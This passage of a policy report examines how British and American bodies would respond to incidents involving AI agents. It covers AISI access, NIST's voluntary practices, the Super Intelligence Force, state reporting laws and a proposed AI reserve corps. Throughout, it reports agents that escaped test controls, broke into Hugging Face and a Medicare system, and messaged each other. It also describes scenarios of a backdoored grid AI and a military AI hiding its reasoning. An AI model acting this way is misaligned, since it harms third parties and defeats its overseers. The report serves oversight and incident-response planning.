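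The government's reactions differed in tone. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly" and that it existed to find such behaviour. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), responded to the summer's incidents in general by calling for real-time oversight and clear response plans. He warned that detecting trouble afterwards would not be enough.

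The institute agreed with much of this. It promised to tighten network controls, add live monitoring that can block an agent, and search its past tests for similar behaviour. On 1 October it published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained. Its staff had gained some experience of reading agents' records under pressure, which few other government employees have.

### Access depends on goodwill

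Companies choose whether to let the institute test their models. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, keep its logs or answer questions. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked ministers whether it was time to review this voluntary approach, according to Westminster Brief. She pointed out that the institute's early tests had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The minister replied that some of the images were already illegal. The Grok case concerns what happens after testing, because access to a model does not by itself give the institute power to block its release.

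The weakness became more obvious in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Anthropic did not provide its Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to certain American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this refusal, Anthropic's second in a month, as part of a pattern.

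By 12 October the institute was testing new American models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* credits Narayan's lobbying for this. The interruption was short, but in an emergency a few weeks without access would last for most of the response. It also showed that the companies' goodwill is not enough to guarantee access if their own government objects.

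The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, defended the voluntary system in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that "trusted relationships" let the institute test models that marked big jumps in capability, and that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). In a written answer in March, Narayan said the tests had also found many vulnerabilities in developers' models (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

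The better argument for starting without legal powers is that it let the institute begin sooner. It was testing unreleased models by February 2024, while the European Commission could not enforce its rules on the developers of such models until August 2026. If Britain had waited for a similar law, it might have gained legal powers but lost two and a half years of practice. The companies may also have shared more with testers who could not fine them. For example, they let the institute switch off their safety filters, which they might have resisted if they had expected a penalty.

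These arguments are strong for routine testing, where both sides benefit, but weaker for incidents, because a company that may have been careless has good reasons to say little. Britain could keep voluntary testing and add legal powers that apply only after a serious incident, such as the power to make companies preserve records and show them to investigators. Even those powers might not settle a dispute with Washington, since an American company could face contradictory orders from the two governments.

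The government has other reasons to stay friendly with the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving up to £200 million in AI model credits to Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, according to HM Treasury. An investigation of either company would be awkward for both sides, though ministers would not necessarily be lenient.

### Who would lead in an AI emergency

No single British body clearly has the job of leading the response to an AI incident. AISI describes itself as a research organisation that tests models, informs policymakers and develops solutions. The NCSC, part of GCHQ, is the national technical authority for cyber security "including AI", according to DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute*. The NCSC would be the obvious body to lead the response if an AI agent hacked into a hospital's systems. In January 2026 the government also announced a Government Cyber Unit to coordinate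 incident response across departments (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government cyber unit announced*), which would also be involved if the target were a ministry. A control incident without a break-in fits none of these remits well.

Ministers have begun to fill the gap. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said a British breach like the one in Australia was "likely, if not inevitable". He announced that the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would develop ways to respond to incidents involving agents (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). They would focus on containing incidents and helping those affected (Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment*, 2026). The government reasoned that such incidents could spread faster and further than existing emergency arrangements can handle (Qazinform's *UK government raises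 concerns over autonomous AI agents*). Joint planning by the three bodies is sensible, but someone will still need to receive the first report of an incident.

It is also unclear whether these bodies have rehearsed an AI emergency together. They had a partial test on 22 October, after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Governments and companies around the world shut down sites for repairs, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the British government took some of its own offline (Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*). This was useful practice at acting quickly on a technical warning, but it did not involve finding a stray agent or getting records from its developer.

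Britain looks better prepared to prevent cyber break-ins than to investigate them. Officials have used frontier models to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems, and a central monitoring service has helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Reporting is less advanced, though the government is considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, criticised the October plans for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. She added that the reporting rules might apply only to operators of essential services (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

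If she is right, the rules would miss cases like the Medicare break-in, which the victim learned about only from the developer.

The most concrete step came in the Budget of 28 October, which set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to "investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit would be the response body that Britain lacks. The institute would be an obvious source of staff, but every specialist who moved would leave a gap in testing. If the unit takes as long to start work as the taskforce did, it will be ready around the end of August 2027.

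## The US AI testing centre and the Super Intelligence Force

Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States, but the US government has not announced a unit like the one for rogue agents that Britain funded in October 2026. Its closest equivalent to the British institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. In October President Trump added the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that may recommend a legal duty to report AI incidents. Neither body is known to have a team it could send to an incident.

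### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, in the same week that Britain made its own taskforce permanent. The centre is part of NIST, which writes technical standards for the Commerce Department. Leading developers agreed to share details of their models, but no law requires them to.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". It became the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, with an emphasis on national security. The centre's current name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told the executive branch to call AI "super intelligence", or SI.

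The centre has had trouble keeping a director. It got a new one in April 2026, but the government fired them within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Bennet reported the resignation in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and by November the centre still had no permanent director.

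The US testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At the $300,000 per specialist assumed earlier, that would pay for 33 people if the centre spent nothing on computers or anything else. A standing team of 40 would cost $12 million a year, more than the centre's budget.

The centre also cannot pay much. Most federal salaries stop at $195,200 and even the most senior ones at $250,600, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000. These figures come from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Recruits from AI companies may also have to sell most of their shares. Mahmood wants Congress to copy a Pentagon hiring authority so that each agency head could appoint up to 20 AI experts with fewer limits on pay and procedure.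 Twenty more specialists would make a big difference to a centre this small.

Meanwhile, the government's need for testing has grown. In June 2026 Trump asked developers to submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. The centre would presumably do much of the testing. Agents are also harder to test than chatbots, because testers have to read every step an agent takes. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake in the process.

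The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform. In August members of Congress began asking why, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the centre. There could be a good reason, since a detailed account of what a model can hack might help criminals. But hospitals and water companies that use these models have lost a public source of information about them.

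### Closer control by the White House

The White House plans to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news website The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the president's science and technology office, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

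Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since the head of government backed both the HealthCare.gov rescue and the British taskforce. Officials could also get a decision sooner in an incident if they did not have to go through NIST and the Commerce Department.

Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn said it is unclear what the government's testers are for, because the administration is encouraging companies to set up their own testing and hire outside evaluators.

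So far the critics' case is stronger, because the White House has gained influence over the centre without visibly increasing its money or legal authority. A later administration could also give the centre a different purpose, as happened to the US Digital Service. Mahmood has the same worry about a future Democratic president, which is partly why he wants Congress to establish the centre in law and give it more money. Such a law could also specify when the centre must publish its results.

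### The Action Plan and the ten practices

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST and the centre to work with the AI and cyber security industries so that the standards, best practices and equipment of existing response teams would cover AI incidents. It also told CISA, the civilian cyber agency, to add AI to the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack. The plan did not propose a separate AI team, presumably because the White House expected cyber responders to learn what they needed.

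On 14 May 2026, ten months after the plan, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. The first guidance for developers came out on 16 October, after the summer's incidents. It consists of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents.

Three agencies wrote them: CAISSI, CISA and the National Security Agency's Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA announced the centre in 2023, under the name AI Security Center, to help protect American AI systems from foreign spies and hackers. The centre was a natural partner because it works with AI companies and publishes security advice, though the NSA is an intelligence agency and shares little with the public.

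The table is based on NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) and on The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Stage | Practices | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Give agents only the access their task needs, send their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and bring in outside auditors |
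| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Define what each agent may do, and plant decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Preserve models and test environments, and have a policy for shutting agents down, including when monitoring fails |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before a restart | Confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown tools work |
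| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Meet any legal duty to report to CISA, tell CAISSI and the NSA centre voluntarily about control incidents and near misses, and publish details early where appropriate |

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the agencies' guidance the most detailed the federal government has issued on cyber security for the closed environments where developers test models. The agencies tell developers to expect that AI agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the developers' controls. They also want reports of near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. In May, OpenAI saw agents leave each other messages and reach the internet, which would probably have counted as at least a near miss.

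The seventh practice might have helped in July, because a proper check of the network limits could have found the gap before OpenAI restarted its hacking test. But the practices leave the decision to restart with the developer's senior leaders.

Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the practices, but a court might eventually compare a developer's conduct with them when deciding whether it had been careless. The agencies took advice from a group within NIST's industry consortium, so some developers may already have agreed that the practices are workable.

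The practices are less useful to victims than to developers. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argued that the guidance leaves victims exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. His criticism is slightly unfair, since the eighth practice is about affected parties, but that practice describes what the developer should do. A public agency that receives an email like the one OpenAI sent to Services Australia would find little in the practices on what to ask or whom to call.

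The practices also don't create a team to respond to incidents. A developer that follows the ninth practice would report a serious incident to a testing centre with a $10 million budget and to an intelligence agency. Both could offer advice, but neither has a public arrangement for sending people to a victim or the developer.

### NIST's plans for more guidance

In November NIST published IR 8621, a report on the May workshop, with a list of further work. The main item is a new version of NIST's standard guide to cyber incident response. MeriTalk reports that a first part would cover cyberattacks involving AI systems and a possible second part would cover harm from misuse or malfunction. NIST also plans to revise its advice on keeping logs and sharing information, and to bring developers, evaluators and other experts together for discussions and exercises.

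Participants described several ways ordinary response methods fail in AI incidents. Responders usually contain an intrusion by disconnecting the affected computer, but an agent may hold passwords and access keys for a dozen other services, which responders would also need to cancel. An AI system can also behave differently each time under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Full logs of what users typed and what an agent did are very useful to investigators but may contain private information.

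Another problem is that the evidence often belongs to someone else. The AI model, the cloud service and the software around them may come from three companies, and a government office may have bought them through a fourth. Participants suggested contracts that give customers audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and access to evidence, according to ExecutiveGov. Federal agencies could ask for such terms without a new law. These terms would not help in a case like the Medicare break-in, because the agent came from outside, and an outside agent can harm organisations that have no contract with OpenAI.

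NIST has set no deadlines for any of this. Sixteen months after the Action Plan, its instruction on incident response had produced a workshop, ten voluntary practices and a list of future documents. The exercises are perhaps the most promising item on the list, because they would at least introduce people who might have to work together to each other. IR 8621 places no duty on developers and provides for no new responders.

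Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill in September that would go further. The Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would set up a five-member federal board to investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks. The board would have no power to regulate, so it could explain what went wrong without also being responsible for punishing the company. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

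### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026, five days after six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel agency and its US Tech Force. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

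The Super Intelligence Force's members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

The four leaders control much of what a response team would need. Kupor could recruit specialists, Michael could lend military specialists, and the FTC can demand documents from companies it investigates. But the force's role is to advise and coordinate, and nothing reported about its charter gives it responders of its own.

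The Super Intelligence Force's charter covers risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, as well as biological threats. According to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, which relays reports by The Wall Street Journal and Politico, the force may consider a law requiring AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. It may also propose automated alerts. Its report to Trump must cover cyber security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation.

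| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | Companies sign the White House accord |
| 4 October | Trump announces the force |
| 15 October | The force meets and adopts its charter |
| 31 December | Companies are due to have an internal safety team and an external auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Companies are due to have minimum internal standards |
| 1 or 12 February | The force's report is due |

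The force has 120 days to report. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the deadline is 1 February if the period began with Trump's announcement and 12 February if it began when the force adopted its charter.

At its first meeting, the force commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability". The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael took on the job of building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and other problems.

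The reporting system would be more useful if it replaced some existing channels. A developer that follows the October practices may already have to notify CISA, CAISSI and the NSA centre, and a fourth contact could add to the confusion. The Medicare case showed the problems that can arise when a company sends a warning to the wrong contact.

#### Jay Clayton on reporting

The force's first case involved Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government had told the company immediately to help those affected, fix its systems and prevent a repeat. The force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility.

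On 17 October Clayton used the visa case to explain why the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). He said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. Unlike a police officer, who can enter a building with a warrant, Clayton could only put pressure on Anthropic. Pressure may be enough when the incident involves some unfinished visa forms and the company is willing to help, but it would be less effective against a developer that disputed the facts.

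Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to that agency and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk. He may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers already have one, which writes rules for its members and can fine them. But a government agency with legal powers supervises that organisation, and AI developers do not yet have an equivalent agency.

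#### The missing cyber agency

CISA had no visible role when Trump announced the force, as *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported the next day. Four weeks later, the agency was still missing from public discussion of the force. Experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

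The concern is reasonable because CISA's field advisers know the people running power grids and water systems, who would be among the victims of a serious incident. The force may not have ignored CISA, even though the announcements do not mention it. The charter calls for work with CISA's parent department, and CISA helped write the October practices. CISA may also have had few people to offer after its staff losses.

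#### The accord and the Justice Department

On 3 December, members of the force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying out the accord. By the end of the year, each company is to have an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models, partly to stop the models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

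These dates make the accord more specific than it was in September. But the companies will still choose and pay the auditors, and the accord remains voluntary. An auditor who knows a developer's systems could be very useful in an incident, but only if the contract allowed them to talk to the government.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The task force coordinates investigations and prosecutions involving AI, includes the FBI, and acts as the department's contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It comes closer than the other new bodies to having the power to obtain a developer's records, because prosecutors can ask a court for a search warrant, but they need grounds to suspect a crime. American hacking law generally requires someone to have acted knowingly or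 intentionally, which may not be true of anyone in a control incident.

### The administration's case against heavier regulation

Trump has said that many people consider AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, and he wants the United States to keep its lead. In his administration's view, a rule that delays an American model gives foreign competitors time to catch up, and the country would lose wealth and military strength. Trump therefore asked the companies in September to police themselves.

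Officials also argue that the government learns more by staying on good terms with developers. Clayton wants "candid and comprehensive" discussions that keep the government informed of each advance without holding companies back. The British institute's experience partly supports this argument, since companies let it test unreleased models with their safety filters switched off.

Mahmood also thinks the government should employ AI experts partly so that it can see which regulations are in the way. For example, a small office that followed the growth of AI computing could have foreseen the shortage of electricity years earlier and removed obstacles to new power plants. He warns that security worries are already discouraging federal agencies from using AI agents, and would like clear guidance to reassure them. People who do not want stricter rules could therefore still support spending more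 on CAISSI.

These arguments are strongest against rules that make a company wait for permission to release a model, and much weaker against a duty to report incidents. A report takes some staff time and may expose sensitive information, but it does not delay a product. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about a break-in that its security team had already recorded, so good relations alone do not guarantee early warning. The administration seems to accept part of this, since it is considering mandatory reporting while opposing what the Justice Department calls "burdensome regulation".

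Democrats doubt that a task force is enough. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it had no lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would lead to real protections or was only for show. A federal reporting duty would probably also need votes from Republican senators, some of whom may be hard to win over because several influential ones reportedly heard nothing about the force before Trump announced it.

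### State reporting laws

Until Congress acts, the clearest American duties to report AI incidents come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

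New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, on 1 January 2027. Reports will be due within 72 hours and will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

California's law would probably have missed the Medicare break-in. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August. If the law had applied from that date, its 15-day deadline would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before the company wrote to Services Australia. A 72-hour deadline would have ended on 15 August.

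California's law does not require developers to hire an outside auditor either, although the largest ones must publish a safety framework and say how they use outside evaluators. The White House accord is stricter on outside audits, but it is not enforceable in court.

The Office of Emergency Services is a sensible place to send an urgent report because it runs a 24-hour warning centre and regularly passes calls on to other agencies. But it mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, so it would need help to judge whether a stray AI agent was dangerous. It would also need to know whom to call in Washington, where at least four bodies now have some claim to the information.

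The state laws may not survive in their present form. The Justice Department's new task force is absorbing a group that Attorney General Pam Bondi set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. If the department got California's reporting rules struck down before Congress passed a federal version, the government would learn of some incidents only if a developer chose to report them.

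## The proposal for an AI reserve corps

A National AI Reserve Corps would be a pool of outside experts whom the US government vets in advance and calls up in an AI emergency. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, proposed the corps in November 2025, arguing that the government usually needs months to bring in an outside expert but might have only days in a crisis. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, first published the paper. Its six authors came from the Institute for Law & AI, Cambridge ERA (a British research programme) and the think tank itself.

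The White House has since taken up part of the idea. A 2026 presidential memorandum orders the creation of an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*. Someone still has to work out how to recruit busy people, pay them and keep them from investigating their own employers.

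### Seven scenarios and eight kinds of specialist

The proposal draws on interviews with current and former officials and outside experts, and on a study of hiring and contract law. It also includes seven scenarios for crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years. In one, a hostile state has planted a hidden trigger in the AI system that defends the power grid. In another, a military AI system sends commanders false warnings of an attack and hides its reasoning. The scenario closest to the events of July 2026 involves an AI espionage agent that breaks out of an intelligence agency's test and copies itself across the internet.

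The work on hiring law is the strongest part of the proposal, since anyone can check the rules. The scenarios are weaker evidence that the government needs outside experts, because the authors chose only crises in which such experts could help a great deal. The authors also acknowledge that nobody has a full list of AI specialists, so any map of where outside experts work is a "best-guess approximation".

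They sort the specialists into eight kinds. The last column counts how many of the seven scenarios list each kind as necessary.

| Kind of specialist | Work in a crisis | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test what a model can do and trace its harmful behaviour to a cause | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Work out why a model acts as it does and how to control it | 6 |
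| Multi-agent interactions | Find out how agents influence each other and stop them from colluding | 4 |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Watch running models, restore earlier versions or shut them down | 4 |
| Adversarial defence | Protect model files and remove hidden triggers | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Find corrupted training data and trace where it came from | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check a model's security controls against official standards | 1 |
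| Application-layer security | Stop users from tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules | 0 |

An appendix adds a ninth kind, security engineering, which covers data centres and the storage of models.

By this count, a small team should start with people who test models. The zero is odd, because in one scenario a criminal tricks a commercial model in this way to design a pathogen. The list is probably more useful for spotting missing skills than for deciding how many people to recruit for each. In July, for example, a specialist in multi-agent systems might have seen sooner why it mattered that OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages.

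Interviewees also said that people with deep knowledge of both AI and a second field, such as biology or cyber security, are extremely rare. One said the government's cyber agencies badly need people who can manage projects combining AI and cyber security.

### Why the authors prefer a reserve to permanent staff

When the authors wrote the proposal, the government's AI testing centre had just over 20 staff, while the leading AI companies employed hundreds of people on safety and security. Some top researchers earn millions of dollars a year. The authors conclude that keeping hundreds of specialists on the federal payroll would cost too much, and that pay limits would probably make it impossible anyway.

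Supporters of a reserve corps think reservists would have fresher skills because they would spend most of the year working on current systems. The government could change the mix of experts as threats changed, without creating or abolishing permanent jobs.

These are good arguments against hiring hundreds of people, but they don't rule out a few dozen. Even at $1 million each, 40 specialists would cost $40 million a year, although the government would need new pay rules to offer salaries that high.

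A reserve also needs permanent experts to decide which reservists to call, brief them and judge their findings. Federal guidance already requires agencies to keep enough in-house expertise to check the work of contractors who do critical jobs. The proposal acknowledges this need for contractors, and the same need would exist with reservists.

### The existing routes into government

O'Brien and colleagues found three hiring routes that suit short emergencies. All three avoid the usual competitive examination and allow people to work only when an agency needs them. A fourth option is to hire a company. The table is based on their comparison.

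| Route | Who is eligible | What work they may do | Who pays | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, after 90 days with their employer | Most technical work, including leading projects; at first for two years, with one extension of up to two more | The government, the employer or both | Usually three to six months, sometimes a year |
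| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone with the right expertise, including company staff | Only work that the agency's regular employees do not do | The government, at a rate of up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or nobody if the expert waives pay | Possibly quick, but internal reviews can slow it down |
| Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules | Usually anyone, though one version is only for academics | Varies; the "critical hiring need" version covers most work but lasts at most 60 days a year | The government, on its normal pay scale | Usually weeks or months; perhaps days for a critical need |
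| Contract | The contractor's staff | Technical work and advice, but no decisions on the government's behalf | The government pays the company | Often several months for a new contract and up to two years at worst; weeks to two months for an order under an existing one |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act excludes the companies that build frontier models, and the proposal describes this as the Act's biggest weakness. But METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations that examined OpenAI's records after the July attack, are non-profits and, according to the proposal, would probably qualify. The Act could therefore have supplied very suitable people for that incident.

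A more serious problem is that the lending employer can end an assignment at any time. A university might agree in a quiet year to lend a professor and then change its mind in a crisis. One academic expert consulted for the paper said that colleagues can struggle to get leave for this kind of service even in normal times.

The expert route is open to company staff, but the more AI specialists an agency employs, the more work its outside experts are not allowed to do. An agency that already tests models could have trouble using this route to bring in an extra tester. Agencies also seem to have little practice with it. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had nine unpaid experts in fiscal year 2021, up from two in the previous period.

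Schedule A may be the easiest route to improve. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the US Tech Force, can add a version for AI emergencies without asking Congress. It could not raise the pay limits, though, because those are mostly set by law.

Anyone an agency hires may also qualify as a special government employee, a legal status for people the agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a 365-day period. The main advantage is that they can keep drawing their salary from an outside employer for the days they serve. Ordinary federal employees generally may not accept outside pay for their government work.

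### Contracts signed before an emergency

The US government could also buy help in advance, as the European Union does with its cyber reserve. In one common type of contract, the government agrees on terms with several firms without specifying how much work it will order, and the firms then compete for each order. FEMA has long used similar advance contracts for disasters.

Waiting several weeks for an order would still be too slow in an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A faster option in the proposal is a "zero-hour" arrangement. The government would vet named experts and give them building passes in advance, and they would bill only for hours worked. The government could also write emergency clauses into ordinary AI contracts so that people already working for an agency could switch to working on an incident.

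Alliant 2, an existing government-wide contract, covers AI, but agencies mostly use it to modernise their computer systems. Its suppliers may have few people who could investigate a frontier model.

If no arrangement is in place, an agency can avoid open competition by showing "unusual and compelling urgency". A complaint from a losing firm would not halt the work. During the Covid pandemic, the government used flexible agreements outside the normal purchasing rules to develop vaccines and treatments. According to the proposal, agencies probably could not use these agreements simply to bring in AI experts, because they are meant mainly for research and prototypes. The Commerce Department, home of the AI testing centre, has no authority to use such agreements in any case.

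Contractors avoid most of the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to federal employees. The proposal presents this as a practical advantage, but having fewer rules makes conflicts like those in the EU's reserve easier to overlook.

### One researcher's route to a first useful day

Suppose an agency calls a researcher at an AI company on 1 March 2027. She is an American citizen with no security clearance, owns shares in her employer and wants to help.

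| Step | Time needed | Could she finish it before an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Three to six months | Yes |
| Secret clearance | Several months | Yes |
| Top Secret clearance with access to restricted intelligence | Six months to more than a year | Yes |
| Conflict check | No typical time | Only partly |
| Accounts, equipment and building pass | A few weeks | Mostly |

If she needs the highest clearance and each step starts only after the previous one ends, the agency hires her between June and September, and she gets her clearance between December 2027 and September 2028, or later. Setting up accounts and equipment takes another three weeks, so she does her first useful work 10 to 19 months after the call. If she needs only a Secret clearance, and assuming that "several months" means three to six, this would take about seven to 13 months.

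An agency could save time by running some of these steps in parallel. If it started her clearance as soon as it chose her, and meanwhile dealt with her appointment and shareholdings, the clearance would determine how long she waited. She could then start after about seven to 13 months, even with the highest clearance.

A determined agency might do much better. It could hire her under the "critical hiring need" version of Schedule A, which might take two weeks, and then give her an interim clearance, which lets people start while investigators finish their checks. According to one interviewee, the Defense Department has recently cut the time for interim clearances to days or weeks. If the interim clearance took two weeks and setting her up took three, she could start about seven weeks after the call, around 19 April. But some agencies let people with interim clearances see so little that they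 can hardly do their jobs, and three weeks of setting up would use about a third of her 60 days.

Most of the delay disappears if the agency hires and clears a reservist before an incident. She could keep her normal job and be on call. When an incident began, the agency would still have to check whether it involved her employer, persuade the company to release her, and brief her on the case. The agency can't finish the conflict check in advance because it doesn't know whose model will be involved.

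Clearing people beforehand is also cheap. A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency a little over $5,000, so 100 would cost about half a million dollars. A harder problem is that investigators often reject people who have used marijuana or other illegal drugs in the past year, even in states that have legalised marijuana. The proposal suggests that agencies shorten this period or grant more exceptions for essential experts.

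The proposal calls for high clearances because no one can predict which secrets a crisis will involve. This makes sense for a military system or a foreign attack on the power grid, but it may be excessive for many other incidents. Much of the evidence in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases consisted of company records. A reserve could have one group with high clearances and another that could start sooner on unclassified work.

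### How the corps would work

A new programme office, perhaps under a National AI Incident Coordinator, would recruit reservists by skill and arrange their clearances. Agencies would ask this office for help instead of competing for the same few experts. Congress would ideally pass a law that created and funded the office and set the rules for calling up reservists. O'Brien and colleagues set no size or budget for the corps and do not say how serious an incident would have to be before the office could activate it.

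Reservists would take part in regular exercises with the agencies they might have to help, perhaps twice a year. Under the proposal, these could take place alongside big AI conferences, which many reservists would attend anyway. Former officials warned that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion about who is in charge. People who have never met could easily waste the first day of an incident sorting this out.

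Members of the corps would have job protection like that of military reservists, which FEMA's reservists received in 2022. The proposal gives three options for pay: normal federal rates, a capped stipend, or a higher scale that Congress would have to approve. It would also encourage employers to make up the difference from members' usual salaries and let their shares continue to vest. This would make service much more attractive, but it would mean that AI companies were paying some of the investigators.

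The proposal lists four possible hosts for the corps. The White House has prestige and experience recruiting technologists, but it lacks the staff to run a large programme. Its priorities also change with each president, as happened with the US Digital Service, which the proposal itself cites as a precedent.

The Department of Homeland Security has emergency powers and experience with disaster volunteers, but several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less willing to serve under it because of its bureaucracy and some of its other work. NIST understands the technology and hosts the AI testing centre, but neither has much experience with emergencies, and the centre is already short of people and money.

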